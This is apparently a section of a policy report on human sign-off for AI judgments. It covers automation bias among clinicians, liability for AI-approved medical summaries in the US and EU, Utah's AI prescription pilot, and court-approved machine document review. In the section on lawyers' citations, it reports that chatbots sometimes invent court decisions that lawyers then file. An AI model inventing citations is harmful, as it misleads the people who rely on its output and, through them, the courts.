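The results of *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this, though they may seem to contradict it. The trial randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and the others 82%, which was not a significant difference, but on the final diagnosis and next steps the AI-first group did 8.9 points better. The AI gave its ordinary advice, which was at least as good as the clinicians'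 own. When an AI is usually right, deferring to it raises the average score even if clinicians catch fewer of its errors. A hospital that chose its workflow by average score could therefore pick the one in which clinicians miss more of those errors.

The trial also found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when it was given the clinician's answers first, compared with 3% when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to record both before the clinician or the AI sees the other's.

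Having experts answer first doesn't fully prevent them from deferring to the AI. The dermatologists had all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. Answering first also takes time, because a doctor can't form an independent view of a patient summary without reading the record.

Once both verdicts are on record, the software can prompt the doctor whenever they differ. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians in four groups. Physicians who were reminded of their responsibility at each disagreement diagnosed 71.7% of cases correctly, compared with 59.2% in the control group. This is promising, but each group had only 24 people, and the reminded physicians also revised their answers more often. The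 paper reports accuracy over all cases, so some of the gain may come from accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice. The prompt also doesn't appear when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake.

A second blind reader has the same weakness. This reader is another expert who judges the case without seeing any earlier verdict, and a third reader settles disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of double reading for eye disease, points out that a third reader can correct an AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them. If a blind reader repeated 39% of the AI's mistakes, as the family doctors did on their difficult cases, about 2% of all cases would still get the wrong verdict even if the third reader always chose correctly. That is better than 3%, but it requires a full expert reading of every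 case.

A hospital can test what a doctor's signature adds by planting verdicts it knows to be wrong in the queue and counting how many the doctor catches. It removes the rest before they reach a patient's record. If the doctor catches 20 of 50, the catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. Planting errors takes less expert time than looking for natural ones. To find 50 natural errors at a 5% error rate, other experts would have to reread about 1,000 cases, which would take about 170 hours.

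*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Shaoshan Liu, 2026) sets out a method for such tests. It compares people's decisions before and after they see advice known to be wrong, which separates those who never knew the answer from those who gave up a correct answer because of the AI. It also measures how people respond to good advice, which matters because, in one set of art questions that Liu reanalyzed, the people who best resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. Planted errors have a good record as a measuring tool, since the mammography experiment and the Pakistani trial both relied on them. Neither tested whether planting errors in everyday work makes doctors more alert.

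None of these experiments tested minimum review times or monitoring of override rates, which are so far only recommendations. A minimum time would rule out the fastest rubber-stamping, such as the insurance denials that Cigna's doctors reportedly signed in about a second each. But a doctor can wait for the timer to run out, or look at the case and still miss the error. In the July mammography study, eye-tracking cameras recorded only slightly fewer and shorter fixations on cancers that the AI had missed (0.44 per second instead of 0.47), while sensitivity fell by 32 points.

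Override rates are more informative if the hospital already knows the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and a doctor overrides it in 0.5%, that doctor catches at most a tenth of the errors. A higher override rate is harder to interpret, because a doctor who overrides 5% of verdicts might be catching every error or overturning only correct verdicts. If managers set a target for overrides, doctors would probably meet it without managers learning whether they had caught any errors.

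### The moral crumple zone

If one of the 600 signed errors injures a patient, the doctor's name is on it. But the doctor didn't choose the AI or decide how many verdicts to review in an hour, and the experiments suggest that most doctors in the same position would miss many of its errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argues, the human operator closest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organizations behind it. If only the signer is blamed, those organizations have less reason to fix the system.

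The liver-biopsy tool is a mild example. The FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for its scores, but in PathAI's validation study they could change a score only when the error was large. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that, for meaningful oversight, a clinician must not only be present but also have the knowledge to judge the output, time to think, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene.

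People who defend signatures often say that responsibility makes the signer more careful. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiologists' professional society, that automation bias decreases when users feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu tested a simple form of this idea by telling one group of physicians that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis. That group's accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 59.2% for the control group, although with so few physicians the true effect could be nearly ten points in either direction. The cases were also simulated, so nobody risked a lawsuit or a license. Still, the result gives little support to hospitals that rely on a warning above the signature line.

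A better defense of the signature is that it gives the patient a named person to question, however vigilant that person was when signing. A patient who thinks the summary left out a drug can ask the doctor who signed it to open the record and explain, and the doctor can correct the mistake. Without a named signer, the patient may face a hospital and a software company that blame each other. The conversation is more useful if the doctor formed a view before seeing the AI's, and patients seem to care about this. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to doctors' use of diagnostic AI disappeared when doctors reviewed its output only after making their own assessment.

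Responsibility also gives the signer a reason to refuse. Doctors who will have to answer for the verdicts can decline to sign them until the hospital shows how the AI judge was tested, or gives them more than a few seconds to review each one. If enough doctors decline, the hospital has to change the workflow. An anonymous reviewer with nothing at stake would have less reason to object.

This defense fails when refusing to sign would hurt the doctor more than signing. A doctor whose employer counts signatures per hour will probably keep signing, and is then in the crumple zone. To give signers real control, the hospital would have to let them send verdicts back without penalty and show them their own catch rates. A hospital that knows its signers catch 40% of the errors and keeps the same workflow has in effect decided to send out the other 600. It should accept part of the blame for errors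 it could predict this way, whatever malpractice law says about the doctor.

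## Who answers when a patient is harmed

Suppose a scan shows a small lump in a patient's lung, and the radiologist recommends another scan in three months. The hospital's AI summary writer leaves the recommendation out of the discharge summary. The AI judge passes the summary, a doctor signs it, and nobody orders the second scan. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer.

The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital or the company that sold the judge. A liability insurer would usually pay any compensation, but patients normally sue the insured person or organization rather than the insurer. In the United States, the legal test depends on the defendant:

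| Defendant | Legal test | What the patient must prove about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who signed | Professional negligence | A reasonably careful doctor would have noticed the omission |
| Hospital, for its staff | Employer's responsibility | An employee was negligent |
| Hospital, for its own conduct | Institutional negligence | The hospital chose, tested or supervised the judge carelessly |
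| Developer | Product liability | The judge was a product with a defective design or inadequate warnings |

The patient must also prove that the error caused the harm. That means showing that a second scan would have found the cancer early enough to change the outcome, which is hard if it had already spread. The developer can also argue that its judge didn't write the faulty summary, and that the same summary would have gone out without the judge. The patient would have to answer that the doctor relied on the judge and would otherwise have read the record.

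### The doctor who signed

According to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026), malpractice law compares a doctor with a reasonably prudent physician in the same specialty and circumstances. If the hospital allowed 30 seconds per summary and most doctors miss such omissions, an expert witness could testify that a reasonable doctor in those circumstances would have missed this one. But the patient's lawyer can reply that the radiologist's recommendation was in the record and the doctor signed without opening it. A jury may well find that more persuasive than research on automation bias.

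In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, also advised that physicians remain responsible for their use of AI and accountable for harm that results. Many clinicians expect this. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a psychiatrist asked about liability for following bad AI advice answered, "Probably yes—because I am the clinician of record." But a family doctor interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* wanted the technology company to accept liability before letting an AI system make decisions.

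The main objection is that doctors can't inspect the tools they answer for. Public Citizen complains that clinicians remain liable while AI health companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. The American Medical Association, which represents US physicians, wants a partial exemption. Under policies reprinted in its *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence* (2026), doctors should not be liable for an AI system's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

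This objection is right about the judge but weaker about the patient's record. The doctor can't know that the judge misses 60% of unsafe summaries unless someone measures and reports it, but the doctor could have opened the radiologist's report. It seems fair to hold doctors responsible for what the record would have shown them, if the hospital gave them time to read it, and to hold others responsible for releasing a poor judge.

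Some duties are beyond any single doctor. A federal rule requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms, according to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024). The AMA opposed the new liability for physicians. A doctor who reviews a few hundred summaries will rarely see enough errors to tell whether the judge does worse for one group of patients, but the hospital can check because it has 20,000 summaries.

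Etkin and Joralemon cite legal scholars who argue that, as clinical AI improves, a doctor's failure to consult it could itself become malpractice. They also think doctors may have to ask patients whether a chatbot has advised them about their drugs, because patients may have stopped taking a medicine on its advice.

### The hospital that chose the judge

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, but many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. In many states, the hospital also has duties of its own. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a young man lost a leg after doctors set it in a cast that was too tight. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the hospital itself could be liable for failing to supervise his care adequately.

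The lung patient could argue that choosing and monitoring an AI judge is part of the same duty. The best evidence would be the hospital's own test results. If managers knew how many unsafe summaries got past both the judge and the doctors, they would struggle to justify keeping the workflow.

This gives hospitals a reason not to run the test, since a hospital that never ran it has no embarrassing result to disclose. Courts could remove much of that incentive by treating the failure to test as negligence. Testing takes specialists' time, but the amount is modest for a hospital that plans to let the judge approve tens of thousands of summaries.

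If a hospital or other organization requires doctors to use an AI system and the requirement prevents them from reducing the system's risks, the AMA wants the organization to bear all the applicable liability. This AMA policy doesn't bind courts, but it would put the cost on the people who can change the workflow.

### The developer, when a doctor stands in between

In the United States, a patient who sues the developer of an AI judge for product liability first has to convince the court that software is a product. The most helpful ruling so far came from outside medicine, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a federal district court held in May 2025 that a chatbot can be a product for claims about defective design. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the company's terms of service, which disclaimed liability, didn't prevent that ruling. The parties settled in January 2026, before an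 appeals court could review it.

A doctor's signature may then protect the developer. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a drug company that adequately warns the prescribing doctor of a risk doesn't also have to warn the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can decide what the warning means for them. Etkin and Joralemon think a developer whose AI reaches patients through a clinician might use the same defense. They note that other scholars doubt that doctors can play this role when they can't see how the AI reached its answer.

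The doctrine covers only warnings, so the patient can still argue that the judge's design was defective. In many states, the patient would have to show that a safer design was feasible. If the judge catches 40% of unsafe summaries, a competing judge that catches 90% and sells at a similar price would be strong evidence against it. If the hospital's employees wrote the judge as a page of instructions for a commercial language model, there may be no seller of a judge to sue, and the patient would probably have to rely on negligence.

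### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), its revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers. A manufacturer is liable for injuries that a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. The rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

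The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results.
2. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
3. If the case is too technically complex for the patient to prove a defect or its effect, the patient only has to show that the defect, or the link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

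The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

A doctor's mistake does much less to protect the developer in Europe. The company can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the doctor also missed the omission, and it can't exclude its liability by contract. According to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable misuse includes mistakes from lack of concentration. A vendor that sells a judge to save reading time would therefore have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee doctors signing without reading.

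It is harder to say what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. An AI judge that catches 90% of unsafe summaries passes the other 10%, so one missed lump doesn't show that it performed worse than people should expect. Courts must also consider whether a product designed to prevent harm failed to do so, and the preamble gives the example of a smoke alarm. A judge that blocks unsafe summaries resembles a smoke alarm, but people expect an alarm to sound at nearly every fire, and nobody has established what they may expect of an AI judge. The company's advertised accuracy will probably matter. The existence of a better judge doesn't by itself prove a defect.

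The directive could also apply to the hospital, because "manufacturer" includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A hospital whose employees write instructions for a commercial language model might therefore be the manufacturer of an AI judge, though a court would have to decide whether writing a page of instructions counts as developing software. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the patient may also have a claim against the model's supplier. National law still governs claims that the hospital gave negligent care.

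These rules cover only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Someone who loses only money because an AI system wrongly denied a benefit would have to claim under a different law.

Patients in some countries may also have to wait. Each member state has until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, with less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. Judges already on the market generally stay under the older rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new ones.

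### Diabetic eye screening without a signature

If nobody signs off on the AI's judgment, the patient cannot sue a signer for failing to notice what it left out. The developer also loses its best defense under American law, because no doctor stands between it and the patient. Etkin and Joralemon say courts have consistently held that in such cases a manufacturer owes its duty directly to the patient. They consider it unsettled whether courts will hold AI developers to strict product liability, negligence or something else.

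One developer, Digital Diagnostics, has voluntarily accepted responsibility. Its product, LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. McKeough explains in *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care* that the system makes the diagnosis without human oversight. Staff who aren't eye specialists can use it in an ordinary clinic. Digital Diagnostics states in its *Company Overview* that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms."

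This arrangement makes sense because a family doctor usually can't check the diagnosis by looking at the photograph. But the promise covers only the algorithm's performance. If the system correctly detects the disease and the clinic never refers the patient to a specialist, the patient is more likely to sue the clinic than the company. A patient who goes blind after a false all-clear might still sue both, and the clinic would then depend on the company having enough money or insurance to pay.

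The AMA wants this to be the general rule. Its policy since 2019 has been that developers of autonomous AI for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. They "must accept this liability", including by carrying suitable malpractice insurance and by stating their acceptance of liability in their agreements with users.

The case for this rule is that developers know the most about their systems' errors and can spread the cost of compensation over every sale. That cost could be large. The better of the hospital's two judges passes about 40 unsafe summaries out of 20,000. If one in 20 of those injures a patient, and the developer pays an average of $50,000 per injury, counting the many patients who never claim, it owes $100,000. That is $5 per summary, 100 times what the best judge in Croxford and colleagues' study cost to run (five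 cents), so an AI judge may look cheap partly because someone else pays for its mistakes.

The rule also gives developers a reason to add a box for a doctor to sign, because they would be liable for autonomous systems but could share the blame for assistive ones. The AMA's newest policy, adopted in June 2026, makes this more likely by calling for AI to be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. A better rule would make the developer's share of the liability depend on whether the signer had the time and information to catch the error.

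### Who is liable in Utah

Under the agreement for its prescription pilot with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of AI Policy, Utah won't enforce certain professional-conduct rules against the company for renewing prescriptions with AI, as long as the company keeps to the terms. The pilot leaves patients' right to sue intact.

The waiver also protects a doctor who is only the named prescriber on these renewals and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. In the pilot's final phase, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request, and the state would not discipline the doctor for that. This is nearly the reverse of a moral crumple zone, because the doctor is named as the prescriber but faces fewer professional consequences for the decision.

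Utah can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. Software has no medical license to revoke, so ending the agreement is the closest equivalent. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical license to something that isn't human (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*).

The agreement with Doctronic waives no legal remedy for anyone the AI harms, and the Utah Department of Commerce says the same of the agreement with Legion. Doctronic also has to protect the two state agencies from claims arising from its work. But a patient who wants compensation has to deal with the company's terms of service, which disclaim liability. For this reason, the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello questions who would be accountable for errors (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

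The agreement preserves only remedies that are "legally available", so a court might have to decide whether the disclaimer takes one away. Utah could avoid the dispute by requiring Doctronic to drop the disclaimer for renewals.

Patients may also have trouble getting evidence. The agreement exempts the AI from telehealth providers' usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision and keep the logs available for review, but the agreement doesn't specifically give patients a right to see them. A patient who suspects that the AI ignored a side effect might have to sue to find out what it asked. The state should require the company to give patients these logs on request.

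The pharmacist could become another defendant. Doctronic has to tell pharmacists when a renewal came from an AI, and pharmacists can send the renewal to a doctor. In the final phase, the pharmacist may be the only licensed professional who handles a renewal before the patient takes the drug. The law firm Quarles' newsletter *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* lists the pharmacist's responsibility for such prescriptions as an open question.

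### Insurance and the shortage of court decisions

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the insurance holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. Utah's agreement requires the company to have adequate financial resources but sets no minimum amount of insurance.

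Holding the AI to a physician's standard may not help a patient who was harmed because the AI lacked information, such as the fact that the patient's kidneys were failing. Doctronic could point out that most physicians who saw the same information approved its renewals. The patient would answer that a careful physician would have asked for a kidney test first. The outcome would depend on whether the court compares the AI with a physician who has only the AI's information or with one who can order tests.

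Other defendants may have gaps in their insurance. A doctor's malpractice policy covers negligent professional care, and the insurer might argue that a software failure doesn't qualify. Policies for technology companies often exclude bodily injury. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies for exclusions before the new European rules apply.

Some insurers are also excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance from January 2026. Medical malpractice insurance is separate, so these forms don't remove a doctor's cover. But a hospital that relies on an AI judge should ask each of its insurers in writing whether it would pay for the lung patient's claim.

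Insurers have few claims to base a price on. Mello told Marketplace in June 2026 that courts hadn't settled the responsibility of companies like Doctronic, mostly because "they have not been asked to yet". Mello also said there was little evidence that many such claims were on the way. Etkin and Joralemon cite only one court ruling on an AI product, *Garcia*, which concerned a companion chatbot and decided only that the case could go ahead. Lawsuits over health insurers' use of AI to deny care have gone further, but they mostly concern coverage rather than malpractice.

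An insurer could make up for some of the missing claims data by asking the hospital for test data before covering an AI judge. It could ask for a random audit sample and a measurement of the judge's sensitivity, and charge more if the hospital had neither. Unlike a regulator, the insurer would lose money if it accepted weak evidence.

A patient has to know that an AI was involved before blaming it, so the shortage of cases doesn't show that AI judges rarely hurt anyone. AMA policy calls for doctors to document AI use in the medical record when it directly affects care, but the lung patient's summary may show only a doctor's signature.

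## How lawyers certify machine document review

Since 2012, American courts have accepted machine judgments about documents that no lawyer has read. During discovery, each side in a US lawsuit must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. A large company may have millions of emails to search, and reading them all could cost more than the case is worth. Its lawyers can instead use technology-assisted review, in which they label a small set of documents, software extends their judgment to the rest, and a lawyer signs to certify the result.

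### From a seed set to a signature

The classic process has five steps:

1. A senior lawyer reads a few thousand documents, the seed set, and codes each as relevant or not.
2. The software learns from this coding and ranks the whole collection. The lawyers code more batches until the ranking settles.
3. They choose a cutoff. Documents above it go to human reviewers or straight to the other side, and the software discards the rest.
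4. The lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate how many relevant ones the software missed.
5. A lawyer signs the response under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

Suppose the software selects 100,000 of a company's 1,000,000 documents, and reviewers find that 80,000 of those are relevant. The software's precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is 80%. A senior lawyer then reads 1,500 of the 900,000 discarded documents and finds 15 relevant ones, or 1%, so the software probably missed about 9,000. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

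$$\text{recall} = \frac{80{,}000}{80{,}000 + 9{,}000} \approx 90\%$$

Recall is what medical researchers call sensitivity. Because the estimate depends on only 15 documents, the number missed could plausibly be from about 5,000 to 14,800, which puts recall between roughly 84% and 94%.

Lawyers call the 1% the elusion rate. It is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which is easy to confuse with the share of relevant documents that the review missed. If the review had found only 8,000 relevant documents and 1% of the discards were relevant, recall would be 47%, so a company that reports only a low elusion rate may have missed most of the relevant documents.

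A lawyer who signs under Rule 26(g) certifies, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and isn't unreasonable. A judge must penalize a lawyer who breaks this rule without substantial justification. The signature covers the process used to screen out emails, but it doesn't certify that the response is complete or that the software made the right decision about any particular email. A doctor who signs a patient summary without reading it appears to promise much more, with less evidence.

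### Da Silva Moore and the open cutoff

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, federal magistrate judge Andrew Peck (2012) wrote what appears to be the first court opinion to approve this kind of review. Five women had sued an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. MSL had about three million electronic documents to search. The two sides agreed that MSL could use software but disagreed about how.

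MSL's senior lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399 documents, then added others from keyword searches, including about 4,000 found with the plaintiffs' own keywords. They planned seven more rounds of training, with at least 500 documents in each, and a final random sample of 2,399 discarded documents. MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers coded in this process, except privileged ones such as legal advice, so the plaintiffs could see whether MSL was training the software to ignore relevant emails.

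MSL also wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, which it expected to cost $200,000 to review. Peck refused to approve a cutoff before seeing the results. A cutoff set in advance could have missed many relevant documents. If 1% of the remaining documents had been relevant, MSL would have missed about 30,000 of them, and recall would have been only about 57% even if all 40,000 selected documents were relevant.

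The plaintiffs complained that the plan set no pass mark for the final sample. Peck replied that the right mark depended on what the missed documents contained. One "smoking gun" might require retraining the software, while several emails that repeated known facts might not matter.

PathAI did the opposite when it tested its liver tool, fixing most of its pass marks in advance. A developer who sees the results first can choose a standard that makes them look good. The court could leave the standard open because the plaintiffs would see the same results as MSL and could ask the judge for more. With no opponent to object, a hospital that postponed the choice would be the only judge of its own results.

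Peck also argued that the human alternative was worse than lawyers believed. In a 1985 experiment, experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found only 20%. A district judge upheld Peck's orders in April 2012, according to Electronic Discovery Law's *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding*.

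### The blind test in the Broiler Chicken case

The simple recall calculation assumes that the human reviewers were right about the 80,000 documents they accepted. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a test that checks the reviewers as well as the software. The case concerned alleged collusion in the chicken industry.

The order divides the documents into those the review identified as relevant, those human reviewers rejected, and those the software excluded from human review. The company draws random samples of 500, 500 and 2,000 from these groups and mixes them. A lawyer who knows the case well then codes all 3,000 without knowing which group a document came from or how anyone coded it before.

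For the company with a million documents, the test might look like this:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted | 80,000 | 500 | 450 | 72,000 |
| Reviewers rejected | 20,000 | 500 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Software discarded | 900,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 9,000 |

Recall is now about 87% (72,000 out of 83,000). The discarded documents are no worse than before, but the blind check also revealed some of the reviewers' mistakes.

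The company gives the results to the other side and to a special master, a person the court appoints to help manage the case. It also hands over every relevant document from the sample that it had not already produced, unless the document is privileged. If the two sides disagree about whether the search is finished, the special master decides, and either side can appeal to the judge.

Under the order, recall of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The parties also have to consider whether the missed documents are important or just repeat others. Companies that used only human reviewers faced the same kind of test. Their test drew 2,500 of its 3,000 documents from those the reviewers had rejected.

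The test's one weak point is that the expert lawyer works for the company being tested. If the lawyer wrongly marks a missed document irrelevant, the other side learns that the document exists but doesn't receive a copy. MSL handled this better by promising to show the irrelevant documents too. A special master could fix the problem by rereading a small sample of the documents the lawyer marked irrelevant.

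### When a language model does the review

A language model doesn't need a seed set. Law firms already write detailed instructions for their human reviewers, and *Beyond the Bar*, an early study of GPT-4 in a live legal matter, used such instructions as the model's prompt. The senior lawyers' judgment goes into the prompt instead of into thousands of labels. This saves time, but the lawyers may not compare their decisions with the model's until they check its results.

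In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison that seemed to show a large advantage for language models. It used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. In one review, the language-model tool Relativity aiR decided which documents were relevant. In the other, older machine learning ranked the documents and people made the final decision. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that 24 people were on the team. An expert separately coded a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The language model had found 88% of those, and the human team 64%.

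In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that the gap depended mostly on who made the final decision. The human team had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so any software whose selections the team filtered could have achieved at most 66% recall. When Cormack and Grossman counted only the documents that both aiR and the human team had accepted, aiR's recall fell to 59.5%.

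They also compared the tools without the human filter. The older software reached 97% recall against aiR's 88%, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because its cutoff selected 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection. Picking that many at random would have given 76% recall. When the tools selected similar numbers of documents, which is a better comparison, the differences were within the margin of error, which is wide with only 73 relevant documents.

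Cormack and Grossman got similar results from an older method trained on just 2,000 of the human team's labels. They developed that method, so they aren't neutral, and Grossman was also the special master in the chicken case. But the result suggests that a law firm with a few thousand labels might not need a language model. The method runs in seconds on ordinary hardware once a computer has converted the documents into numbers.

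The reanalysis also shows how much recall depends on who judges relevance. The expert and the human team agreed on only 32% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. In earlier studies of professional reviewers, this overlap ranged from 16% to 35%. Even when one expert coded the same documents twice, the overlap was only 60% to 81%. A recall of 90% therefore means that the review found 90% of what one lawyer considers relevant, and another lawyer might get a very different figure from the same documents.

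Courts have so far treated language models much like the older software. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accused LinkedIn of illegally monopolizing a market. LinkedIn ran 25 keyword searches and then had aiR make the final relevance decisions, while people checked samples of them. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the ruling the first federal decision to accept a generative AI tool for this purpose, though the subscribers hadn't challenged that use.

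The subscribers had asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of people checking the AI's work. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused their request on June 30, 2026. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that a party must point to a "specific deficiency" in what it received before it can investigate its opponent's search. The subscribers had pointed only to the size of the collection, 204,444 documents.

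The general rule is useful because without it, every lawsuit could turn into a second lawsuit about searching. But it is close to circular for elusion estimates, since sampling the discards is the usual way to find out whether something is missing. The subscribers might still discover a gap by chance, for example if a former employee has an email that LinkedIn should have produced. If LinkedIn had already done the sampling, providing a short table of the results would have taken little effort.

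The ruling doesn't bind other courts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*. It also depended on an earlier order in the case that required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use such a tool, whereas the order in the chicken case had guaranteed the test results in advance. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) gives the practical lesson in its title and contrasts the LinkedIn case with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which both sides agreed on rules for generative AI review beforehand.

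### Why lawyers have to check every citation

A lawyer who is allowed to leave 900,000 documents unread must still check every case cited in a brief. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers have repeatedly cited them in filings. In September 2026, Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reported that a federal judge had barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after the lawyer relied on fictitious citations and holdings in three filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs.

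The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented, which had passed 500 decisions worldwide by late 2025. Many of the cases involved people who represented themselves, and some ended without a penalty, so the total isn't a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also includes only inventions that somebody caught. Judges are worried about misuse of AI, which was among the main topics at a major meeting of judiciary leaders in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*.

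The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how lawyers' existing ethical duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers have to understand the limits of the tools they use, protect clients' confidential information and check AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules for lawyers.

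How much checking a lawyer has to do depends on the tool and the task. The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate, the lawyer may not have to read every contract. The opinion accepts this calibration-set argument for contracts but not for citations in a court filing.

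The two tasks differ in the number of items to check and the harm one error can do. If a chatbot invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one invented case, and a single one can mislead the judge. Checking all 30 takes two and a half hours at five minutes each. Reading the 900,000 discarded emails would take 15,000 hours at one minute each, and most of the relevant ones among them might only repeat what the other side already has.

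A hospital's AI-written summary resembles a legal citation because one error can hurt someone and a doctor can find it by opening the record. But there are 20,000 summaries, and each takes ten minutes to check. The hospital's problem combines the high stakes of a citation with some of the volume of document review, so neither of the lawyers' solutions fits it perfectly.

### Proposed Rule 707

Lawyers use AI document review to find evidence, but the AI's judgments about the documents aren't evidence. At trial, a judge decides whether to admit each email based on what the email is, regardless of how the lawyers found it. Peck therefore held that Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires expert witnesses to use reliable methods, doesn't apply to search software.

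The question changes if someone wants to show a jury the AI's rating. In the lung patient's lawsuit, the hospital might want to tell the jury that its AI judge rated the discharge summary safe. Rule 702 would apply if an expert witness relied on that rating, but it isn't clear that it would apply if a hospital clerk just printed the rating out.

Proposed Rule 707 is meant to close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee responsible for the evidence rules decided on May 7, 2026 not to move forward with it for now and rewrote the rule instead, as committee chair Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

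The new draft covers only AI evidence and requires a party to tell the other side that it plans to use it. The party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. In its draft note, the committee also suggests asking whether those tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the opponent could access it.

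A high agreement rate on 300 summaries would probably not be enough for the hospital under this draft. The lung patient's lawyer could ask how many of the 300 were unsafe, and whether any had left out a follow-up scan.

Commenters on the original proposal disagreed about whether the rule is needed. According to Furman, some wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties already introduce AI results without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage the practice. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

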